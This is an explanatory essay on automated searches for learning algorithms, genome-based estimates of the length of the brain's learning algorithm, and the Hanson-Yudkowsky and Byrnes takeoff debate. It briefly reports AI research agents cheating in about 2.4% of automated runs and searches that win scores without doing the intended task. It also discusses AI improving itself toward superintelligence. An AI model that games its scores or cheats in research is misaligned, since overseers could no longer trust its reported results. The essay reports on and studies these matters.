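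Each program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an example into a prediction, and Learn runs after each training example and can change anything in memory. Every line applies one of 65 operations that students typically learn by high school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out derivatives, so the search could find gradient descent only by building it from these operations.

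To score a program, the system trained it on 8,000 examples to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny pictures, then measured its accuracy on 2,000 others. The program's score was its median accuracy over several such tasks. In each cycle the system deleted the oldest program, picked ten at random, copied the best of the ten and usually made one random change to the copy. The main search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, or about 137 core-years. At the highest speed the researchers report, 10,000 programs a second on each core, it could have tested at most about 4 × 10^13 programs.

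Good programs are very rare in this space. On the simple task of fitting a linear formula, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-written method, even though the researchers had set the program length to the correct value and allowed only the necessary operations. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on that task. On data with a nonlinear pattern, random search found nothing.

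Evolution did find something there. The researchers labeled examples with a small neural network whose weights were random, then searched for a program that could reproduce the labels. When they scored programs on a single task, the winning program simply contained that network's weights. When they used 100 tasks, each with different weights, the winning program had to learn. It had 14 instructions and trained a two-layer network. For an example x with label y, it computes

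prediction = u · max(0, Mx),

where M and u hold the weights of the two layers. It then sets e = η × (y − prediction), with η as the learning rate, and updates

M ← M + e (s × u) xᵀ and u ← u + e s,

where s is a list with a 1 for every positive number in Mx and a 0 for the rest. The update to M is exact gradient descent. The update to u is a rough version, since the exact one would use the size of each positive number and not just its sign. For this experiment the researchers had limited the operations to those that such a network uses.

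The main search allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn. The best program classified 84.06% of held-out images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear method, with equal compute for tuning all three. It also beat both on three other image datasets. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied two noisy copies together through a table of weights, normalized its gradients and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weight tables from training. Researchers had used versions of all these techniques before.

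*AutoML-Zero* shows that a search can assemble a known learner from arithmetic, but only a small one. The method was unlikely to match the strongest networks of 2020, because its search space can't express convolution and has no loops. Without loops, evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

### Lion: an optimizer from program search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, a later Google team (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched only for the optimizer. Each candidate program received the current weights, gradient and learning rate, plus two variables for storing history. It could have any number of statements, built from 45 mathematical functions. The search started from AdamW, a standard version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW takes nine statements in the paper's notation. Starting from a known method mattered,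 because the best of 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

The score came from a small training run of up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2, a Google AI chip. Each search used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The system had to score only about a tenth of them, because the rest were equivalent to programs it had already scored. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

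Programs that do best on small tasks often fail on larger ones. The team checked 50 searches against a task about 500 times larger, and in half of them performance on the larger task started to fall early, while the score on the small task was still rising. They therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

The surviving program had 12 statements, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that turned out not to matter. In place of AdamW's division by a running average, it divided a number by the square root of its own square, which always gives 1 or −1. The researchers removed the useless parts by hand and were left with six statements, which they named Lion:

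d = sign(0.1g + 0.9m)

m ← 0.01g + 0.99m

w ← w − η (d + λw)

Here g is the gradient, m a running average of past gradients, w the weight, and λ the strength of the shrinking. Suppose w = 0.5, g = 0.2, m = −0.01, η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. The mixture is 0.02 − 0.009 = 0.011, which is positive, so d = 1. The new average is 0.002 − 0.0099 = −0.0079, and the weight becomes 0.5 − 0.0001 × 1.05 = 0.499895. If g and m had both been a thousand times smaller, the weight would have moved by the same amount. Lion saves memory by storing one number per weight where Adam stores two.

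In the team's own tests, Lion raised an image classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, and on one image test it matched AdamW with a fifth of the compute. On two small text datasets, it reached the same loss 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In the largest language test, which trained models of 1.1 billion to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, Lion and AdamW had the same loss throughout training, although the models trained with Lion did slightly better on test questions. Google has used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads.

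An independent test gave a similarly mixed result. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers using 2,900 training runs and about 30,000 GPU-hours. On a model of 124 million weights, Lion did poorly when each step used only about 16,000 tokens, as expected, because the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong. With eight times as many tokens per step, it beat AdamW in short runs, which fits Chen and colleagues' report that Lion's advantage grows with the number of examples per step. In longer runs, AdEMAMix consistently led. It is a hand-designed extension of AdamW that adds a second, slower running average.

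Developers of large models have shown more interest in Muon, an optimizer designed by people, than in Lion, which was found by automated search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Muon the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade and lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises Lion for being compact and readable, but warns that optimizers found on small tasks need careful checking at larger scales.

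### DiscoRL: a learning rule made of weights

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL uses meta-learning, in which one learning process produces another, to search for a reinforcement-learning rule. Ordinarily, people decide what an agent should predict, usually a value function, and write the rule, such as temporal-difference learning, that updates its predictions and policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an earlier attempt to learn both what to predict and how to learn from it.

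*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) did this at a much larger scale. A second neural network replaces the hand-written rule. It takes in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Many agents learn in many games at once, and training adjusts the second network so that agents following its targets collect more reward. The researchers did not specify what the predictions should mean, but found that some of them anticipated large rewards and how unpredictable the agent's own choices would become.

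The first version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari games and beat the earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). Scores on this benchmark usually divide an agent's margin over random play by a human player's margin, so Disco57's margin was about 14 times the human one, averaged over the middle half of the results. Disco57 also worked in games it had not trained on, including NetHack, a dungeon game with many rules. A second version, Disco103, trained on a more varied set of environments and did better still.

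The rule held up outside its training games and improved with more varied experience. But *DiscoRL*, Google DeepMind's code release, supplies the rule as a file of weights, and a program that applies the rule needs that file, just as Carlini's short C program needs GPT-2's weights. It is also unclear whether weights are the best form for such a rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning one.

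### AlphaEvolve: a language model makes the changes

Random changes to a program are mostly useless. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to write the changes instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a cycle in which the system keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The system can also sort programs by properties such as their length to keep the population varied, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

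A language model trained on a great deal of code rarely generates nonsense, so good programs make up a far larger share of the attempts than they would in a blind search. But the search depends on a very large trained model, so AlphaEvolve can produce a compact program even though the system that finds it is not compact.

Most of AlphaEvolve's published results are not learning algorithms. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists improvements to data-center scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes one exception, in which AlphaEvolve was used to find learning rules for games with hidden information, such as poker. It found VAD-CFR, a variant of a known method called regret minimization, in which a program plays repeatedly, records how much better each alternative move would have done,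 and shifts toward the moves that would have done better. VAD-CFR changes how it discounts this record according to how volatile the record is, and it beat the best existing methods.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system from another group, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. This supports the general method, but these were algorithm and optimization problems, not searches for a better learning algorithm.

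### Agents that edit training code

Autoresearch, which Karpathy used to have agents edit nanochat's training code, gives the language model more freedom. After each edit the agent trains a small model for at most five minutes and keeps the change if the score on held-out text improves. Fortune (2026) reported that the system ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, the time nanochat needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In another run, on eight H100 chips, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List.

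The changes repaired and adjusted a transformer. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in attention and a set of weights that lacked regularization, a penalty that keeps weights from growing too large. People had overlooked both in code they had already tuned carefully, so the search was useful even though the ideas were familiar.

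Some of the improvements were probably luck. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and scores varied only by chance, an agent that kept every change that beat its best score so far would still have kept about six. adlrocha's *Auto-research* quotes Karpathy's remark that "These things are fragile" and reports that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. The 11% improvement on the larger model is better evidence because it comes from a different model and a different measure.

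Anthropic reports much larger gains on a task of its own. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports average speedups of about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

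Anthropic measured its own models on its own task, and it warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative, since each received the same kind of task. The closest outside evidence is autoresearch, which gained only 11% because it started with code that people had already made fast. Neither autoresearch nor Prime Intellect's agent logs, which also come from outside Anthropic, are a replication of the 52× speedup.

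A faster program that must pass the same checks as the original should learn about the same thing in less time, and its code may well be longer.

### What people supplied

| Search | Starting program | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Empty | Accuracy on tiny pictures | 14 instructions, in the restricted search |
| Lion | AdamW | Accuracy or loss in short training runs | Six statements |
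| DiscoRL | No existing rule | Reward in many games | A file of weights |
| AlphaEvolve | Usually a simple solution | Evaluator written by the user | A readable program |
| autoresearch | nanochat | Loss after at most five minutes of training | About 20 edits |
| Anthropic's task | A working training program | Speed, with correctness checks | A faster program |

Even *AutoML-Zero*, which began its search with empty programs, relied on many human choices. Real and colleagues chose the operations, had the learner see one labeled example at a time, and measured success by its accuracy on new examples. Lion's search received the gradient as an input, so it did not have to discover gradient descent. People or budget limits also determined when each search stopped, which was after five days for *AutoML-Zero*, about three for each Lion search and two for autoresearch.

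People also did a lot of work after the searches finished. In *AutoML-Zero*, the evolved code sometimes used an expression as a learning rate only because its value happened to work well on the training tasks. The researchers had to read the code to find these expressions and replace them with numbers they could tune.

The score is the hardest part to supply, because a search will favor any program that scores well, even one that doesn't do what people want. The *AutoML-Zero* program that stored the weights of its single task got a good score without learning anything. A score can also take a long time to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months with AlphaEvolve finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to steer the search toward valid solutions.

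Agents instructed in plain language have the same problem. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ideas in about 60 hours. It developed a training method that used about 2,400 examples and improved the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. People chose the problems, supplied the models and compute, and judged the results. Anthropic found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated research runs, or about 2.4%.

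In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23%. The agents used 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

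### New learners or better versions of old ones?

By this evidence, searches mostly improve or rediscover known learning algorithms. *AutoML-Zero* assembled backpropagation, Lion closely resembles an older hand-made optimizer called signSGD, VAD-CFR modifies regret minimization, and autoresearch tuned a transformer. DiscoRL moved furthest from known algorithms, because people did not decide what its agents should predict, but those agents are still neural networks that improve a policy by trial and reward.

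*OPTScientist* (2026) suggests a reason for this pattern in optimizers. A search that may write any code produces many invalid or brittle programs, while a search limited to a narrow set of options is easier to check but finds only variants of known mechanisms. *OPTScientist* instead uses a small programming language that guarantees valid optimizers but still allows several kinds of mechanism.

The main obstacle may be finding a better algorithm rather than scoring it with little compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM already shows in runs much smaller than a five-minute test on eight H100s, so a search that happened to produce a transformer would have detected the improvement. But turning an LSTM into a transformer means replacing a few dozen lines together, and many of the intermediate versions would probably score worse than the LSTM. Evolution that changes one statement at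 a time tends to discard those versions. A language model can rewrite the whole block at once, so it could make this change, but only if it proposes the right design.

### Length and cost

Finding Lion took about 500 chip-days for each of its six statements. A formula from Chen and colleagues gives about 2 × 10^19 possible six-statement programs with 45 functions, six variables and two inputs per statement, not counting different choices of numerical constants. Their searches generated 2 to 3 million programs. Starting from AdamW and keeping partial improvements therefore greatly helped the search.

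The search still used little compute compared with the training runs it was meant to improve. Google's large target runs take days on 512 newer TPUs, and six days on 512 chips is about 3,000 chip-days. If Lion had halved the compute needed to train large language models, one or two runs would have saved as much compute as the search used. But in the team's largest language test, it saved no compute during pre-training.

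Autoresearch was even cheaper. Nanochat's price of $48 for about two hours on a machine with eight H100s implies a cost of roughly $1,150 for two days, not counting the language model that drives the agent. The 11% improvement saves about $5 on each nanochat run, so the search would pay for itself after about 220 runs. The same percentage would save $11 million on a $100 million training run, if the changes still worked at that size.

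These searches either found short programs or edited long ones. Naming only the operations in a 14-instruction *AutoML-Zero* program takes about 73 bits when the full list of operations is available, while a 10,000-byte learner is 80,000 bits long. None of the searches built a program of that length from scratch. The agents that now work on programs as long as nanochat start with thousands of lines of code that people wrote, increasingly with AI help.

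## How long is the brain's learning algorithm, judging by the genome?

Natural selection preserves roughly 25 to 100 million bytes of the human genome. If half of that concerns the brain, which is a guess, the brain's inherited design is about as long as a program of 500,000 to 2 million lines. This is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, and Carmack's figure of tens of thousands of lines is well below it. The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections, so most of the wiring must come from general rules, chance and experience.

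### From base pairs to bytes

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is 750 million bytes. A person inherits two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

Genome size is a poor guide to an animal's complexity. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Much of the human genome consists of old copies of sequences that once spread through it. These copies have since picked up different mutations, which a lossless compressor has to keep. Specialized compressors get the genome down to roughly 1.6 bits per base pair, or 600 million bytes in total.

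Most of the remaining differences don't matter to the organism. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) explains how biologists look for the ones that do. Over tens or hundreds of millions of years, mutations have altered unimportant bases, while selection has tended to preserve important ones. A base that has changed less often across species than expected by chance is called "constrained" and probably does something useful.

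Each constrained base adds at most two bits to the description. If n positions each need one particular letter and the rest can be anything, a random sequence works with probability 4^−n. As with trained weights, a random seed and the number of the first draw that works then specify such a genome in about 2n bits, however many unconstrained positions there are.

### How much of the genome is constrained?

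Estimates of the share of the genome under constraint range from about 3% to 13%. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 mammal species and finds 101 million constrained bases, or 3.5% of the genome, under a strict statistical test. It also reports that about 13% is under some degree of constraint. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* uses a looser test on single bases and gives 7.1% across mammals and 3.1% across primates. Constraint is harder to detect among primates because their genomes have had less time to diverge.

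The most recent estimate uses variation among living people. Selection keeps harmful mutations rare. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the mix of rare and common variants to estimate that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9% of the noncoding genome, the 99% or so that does not encode proteins. Adding the 30 million or so sites where a mutation would change a protein gives a total of about 60 to 75 million bytes. This method also catches sites that became important too recently to show up in comparisons between species. Fewer than 20% of the harmful noncoding mutations fell in the 5% of noncoding sites most conserved across species.

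Some biologists count much more of the genome as functional, because cells copy or bind a large part of it. Critics reply that this activity can be noise, as *Genomic indicators of gene function* explains. Selection is the better test for measuring description length, because a description need not specify sequences that could change without consequences.

Measuring selection on individual letters may still miss some of the genome's information. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of the worm *C. elegans*, finds that selection removes most large insertions and deletions, even in the DNA between genes. Some stretches may therefore need a certain length while their letters are free to vary. But recording any length up to 1,000 bases takes only ten bits.

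### The brain's share

Nobody has measured how much of the constrained genome concerns the brain, and the question has no clear answer because many genes serve the whole body. For example, the protein RHEB is active in the brain. It has 184 amino acids, and its gene uses three bases for each, or 138 bytes in total. But RHEB also helps control how cells grow and multiply in other organs.

Even the genes that work only in the brain do more than define a learning algorithm. They also specify how to build neurons and keep them alive, and they shape inborn behavior. A program that learned as people do could leave out the cell biology.

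| Step | Kurzweil's figure, 2010 | Recent figures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, in bytes | 800 million | 750 million | Measured |
| After lossless compression | 50 million | about 600 million | His figure is asserted, the other measured |
| Constrained share | Not used | 25 to 98 million | Inferred from measured genomes |
| Half of that for the brain | 25 million | 13 to 49 million | Assumed |
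| Lines of code, at 25 bytes each | 1 million | 500,000 to 2 million | A convention |

Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is about 7% of the genome, which is within the range of recent estimates for the constrained share. The figure is therefore reasonable, although lossless compression doesn't produce it.

### Kurzweil and Myers

Kurzweil presented this reasoning at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, according to Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Terry Sejnowski, who headed a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

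The biologist PZ Myers disputed the first premise in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, denying that the genome contains the brain's design. He wrote that it contains molecular tools and regulatory sequences that make cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain develops through interactions among billions of cells. He concluded that the genome is "not the program; it's the data", and that the program is development itself. He had earlier argued in *The genome is not a computer program* (2008) that cells' activities generate additional information as an organism develops.

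Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome. He had used the genome as one of several arguments against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also argued from repetition, saying that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. Myers quoted the reply in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* and answered that the size of a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of the process it starts. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not reveal how much information went into the software that runs on it.

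The inequality for trained weights helps to sort this out. Let B be a newborn's brain, G the genome, E everything the embryo receives from its surroundings, and R the chance events of development. Then

K(B) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + K(R) + c,

where c covers the cell and the physics that carry out the process. Development can be enormously intricate without adding a term of its own, just as a long training run adds compute and no description length. Kurzweil's bound is therefore sound if E and R contribute little that matters.

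R is probably the largest term, since chance affects where individual connections form. Myers pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake, and that the genome does not specify the differences. But identical twins differ in such details despite sharing a genome, and both normally learn to talk and reason. So a designer could presumably replace the chance events with any others of the same kind.

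The role of the environment is harder to dismiss. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with the environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted that the modules of the cortex simply repeat, because each copy has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. But if the genome doesn't specify that pattern, it must come from chance or from input. In AI terms, input counts as data, and Kurzweil had already said that the brain would need training. Myers's comparison with a processor and its software makes the same distinction, so it is an argument against a short description of the adult mind but not against a short learning algorithm.

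Myers's argument about method was stronger. We can know that a compact description exists without knowing what it is, and running the genome as a program would mean simulating how the proteins it encodes interact. In 2010 Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. AlphaFold has since made it much easier to predict a protein's shape, but that is only part of the problem.

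Another difficulty is that a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. The egg supplies the machinery that turns genes into proteins, and chemistry makes those proteins fold, stick together and spread without any instructions in the DNA. In the terms of the invariance theorem, the cell and its chemistry are the language, and imitating them on a computer might take a lot of code. But the genome itself encodes most of the egg's machinery, and mouse and human eggs work in much the same way, so the egg is unlikely to contain much hidden information about human intelligence. It is less certain how much code a given length of DNA corresponds to, because some of what chemistry does without instructions may take many lines of Python, and 25 bytes of DNA may do more or less than one line.

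### The genomic bottleneck

Zador compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with over 1,000 connections each, or about 10^14 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. Listing the target of every connection therefore takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Recording the strength of each connection would take a few more bits per connection, but he suspects that the brain doesn't set strengths very precisely.

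*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives a similar estimate of 1.3 × 10^16 bits for listing each neuron's neighbors, using 64-bit numbers as labels. By either estimate, the entire genome could hold only a tiny fraction of the list.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify its wiring. The worm has 302 neurons with about 7,000 connections, and a table of which neurons connect to which takes 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits. The wiring is largely the same in worms of the same inbred strain.

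In a larger brain, the genome has to specify rules for connecting neurons. A rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbors would wire a grid of any size, though the grid wouldn't be very useful. Real rules can depend on molecules on the surfaces of cells, which growing nerve fibers use to find their targets. Such a rule is short no matter how many neurons follow it, just as the code for a transformer stays the same length when a developer adds layers.

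Zador argues that most animal behavior is innate, so he does not conclude that the genome encodes a simple general-purpose learner. A spider is born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice of different species dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. On his account, evolution is an outer loop of learning that stores its results in the genome, and an individual's lifetime is the inner loop. The 25 million bytes would then combine a learning algorithm with a compressed record of what earlier generations learned. This agrees with Karpathy's view that pre-training on text does part of evolution's job. It also means that we can't compare the genome with training code alone, because part of the genome corresponds to data.

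### Generating a network from a smaller one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested how far they could compress a working network by generating its weights from rules. Their "p-network" does a task, such as reading handwritten digits, and a much smaller "g-network" represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which represents its molecular markers. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates all the p-network's weights.

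The researchers first trained the p-network briefly on the task, starting from random weights. They then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy became the p-network's new starting point. For the digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well the generated network performed before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Score without further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
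|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photographs | 1.4 million | 92× | 76% | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a video game | 3.3 million | 492× | Close to the trained score | |
| Running with a simulated cheetah | | 4.9× | Close to the trained score | |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on the first two tasks. Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced accuracy to that level, so the g-network had captured the pattern of connections as well as the typical size of the weights. In *BeamRider*, performance stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression.

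Compression sometimes improved what the network had learned. Simulated cheetahs controlled by uncompressed networks often moved in odd ways, like sliding along on their backs, while those controlled by compressed networks ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster to 50% stronger gravity. A g-network trained on photographs, with 92 times fewer parameters than the original network, helped a new network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. But a g-network trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. On the photographs, the compressed network started ahead of an ordinary one but did not learn faster.

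The experiments therefore show that some trained networks can be described much more briefly than by listing their weights. The 322-fold compression replaced 636,010 numbers with 1,973, or about 8,000 bytes at four bytes each. The experiments provide no direct evidence about the length of a learning algorithm, because the g-network stores a finished skill and the researchers wrote the training procedure separately. The researchers mention optimizing wiring and learning rules together as a possible extension.

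The largest compression, about 3,500-fold, is also far short of the 600,000-fold needed for a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues expect the possible ratio to grow with the network, because labels for N neurons need only log₂ N binary digits each. A brain of 10^11 neurons would need 37 digits per label, compared with the 10 they used for the digit reader. A small g-network can therefore address every connection in a very large brain, though this doesn't show that it could produce a useful brain.

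*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks with memory. The network reads a string of bits and reports, for example, whether the last n bits contain an odd number of ones. Training starts with one module of 20 to 80 neurons that handles n = 2. Each time the network learns the task for one n, the program adds a copy of the module for the next n. The wiring inside the copies stays fixed, but the links from one module to the next must differ.

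A g-network with three layers of 16 neurons generates those links. With modules of 80 neurons and a network that handles every n up to 40, training the links directly means adjusting 38 × 80 × 80, or about 243,000, weights. That number grows with every new level, whereas the g-network, with roughly 3,000 adjustable numbers at that size, hardly grows. Networks with small modules also tolerated random disturbances to their links better when a g-network had generated the links. The tasks are much simpler than anything a brain does, but they show one way a fixed set of rules can wire a growing network that goes on to learn.

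### Genome and code on one scale

Kurzweil's conversion implies 25 bytes a line. Ordinary code takes more, about 40 bytes a line in nanochat, but he was converting a compressed genome, and code also shrinks when compressed. The table applies his rate to everything.

| Item | Lines | Bytes, at 25 a line |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | 5,000 |
| nanochat | 8,304 | 208,000 |
| Carmack's "tens of thousands" | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.25 to 2.25 million |
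| SGLang, a production serving program | nearly 300,000 | 7.5 million |
| Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | 1 million | 25 million |
| Half of the constrained genome | 0.5 to 2 million | 13 to 49 million |
| SGLang and PyTorch together | about 3.6 million | 90 million |
| Whole genome | 30 million | 750 million |
| List of the brain's connections | 18 trillion | 460 trillion |

Carmack's figure is between 11 and 100 times smaller than Kurzweil's, so the genome could easily hold a program that short but gives no particular reason to expect one. If Carmack's figure is right, the learning algorithm takes up between 1% and 9% of the brain's share of the genome, and cell biology, inborn behavior and inefficient coding take up the rest. That is possible, but no one has measured these parts separately.

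Kurzweil's estimate is 5,000 times the length of microgpt but less than a third the length of a production stack. Most of the stack has little to do with learning, though, so its length doesn't show that developers have already written more of a general learner than the genome encodes.

### What the size of the genome can limit

The genome's length is an upper limit on the length of the inherited design, given a cell to read it. The same design might fit in a much smaller space, because natural selection puts little pressure on DNA to be concise. But engineers could need more code than the genome contains if they solve the same problems in a clumsier way.

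The limit does not cover what a person learns. An adult's knowledge of a language, a trade and a neighborhood comes from years of experience, not from the genome.

The size of the genome also doesn't measure how hard the design was to find. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, far too many for blind search. Evolution kept partial successes, as the search that found Lion did, but on a much larger scale. Zador estimates that quadrillions of animals contributed to the brain's wiring rules over hundreds of millions of years.

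## Would a short program mean a sudden jump in ability?

A short program for general AI would not by itself cause a sudden jump in ability. The jump would be sudden only if weaker versions of the program were nearly useless and the compute and data it needed were already available. Byrnes thinks both conditions will hold for a learner that works like the brain, but his critics doubt it. The history of language models supports the critics, although it may not apply to a very different learner.

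Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI of modest ability to superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability.

### Deep insights or accumulated content

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on a blog they shared. The posts, with later additions, make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve so much within weeks or hours that it could produce technology that would take people decades. His reason was recursion, in which an AI's improvements to itself help it make further improvements. An AI that writes a better chess program improves only at chess, but one that finds a better way to store and retrieve memories can install that method in itself and do its next piece of research with a better memory. He argued that human inventions such as science never worked this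 way, because they left the brain's circuitry unchanged.

Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k more. If k is 0.9994, a population of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to two or three after 10,000 rounds. If k is 1.0006, it grows to about 400,000. A small change that takes k past 1 therefore has a large effect, and he thought an AI's ability to improve itself would have a similar threshold.

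He also held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights. This claim is about what programmers need to understand, not how long the code would be. In 2002 he had dismissed the hope that one unifying idea would explain the mind, but several deep insights could still fit in a fairly short program.

Hanson replied that most useful inventions need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. They were many years ahead and had a plan for improving their own tools, yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern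 software would have changed the outcome. He later compared minds to cities. Cities work well because people have got many details right, he argued, so no theorist could design a vastly better New York in one stroke.

By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He accepted that an AI could pull away from everyone else if a single insight made it much better at finding the next one, but he thought such insights were rare.

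Both men appealed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took human dominance as a sign that a modest change in brain design can have enormous effects. Hanson credited culture, arguing that humans could accumulate knowledge because they had language to pass on what they learned, and free hands and wide ranges that gave them more use for it. The brains of the two species differ by the same amount on either account, so we can't use the comparison to determine how many insights a designer needs.

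Language models have since supported parts of each position. Hanson predicted that the abilities of future AI would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", which fits the large shares of progress due to data and compute. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (Skarupke, 2026) reports that the code of a modern open model still looks much like the 2017 transformer, but that developers have changed almost every detail through many separate improvements. Hanson would have expected this too. But he also defended Lenat's Cyc as a serious route to AI, while Yudkowsky dismissed its hand-entered facts as fake knowledge. Language models got their content through general learning from text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many things. The sudden, self-driven jump that Yudkowsky expected has not happened so far.

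### Byrnes's argument, premise by premise

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes revives the idea of a sudden takeoff without relying on self-improvement. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that people will reach superintelligence soon after finding it.

Byrnes regards the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats everywhere. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. With this same design, people learned farming, science and rocketry, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes also cites deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical sign language without being taught one. He admits that nobody knows how the units work, and that existing simulations of them are toy models without practical uses. The repetition is a good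 reason to expect a design far shorter than a list of the brain's connections, but its length is a guess until someone works the design out.

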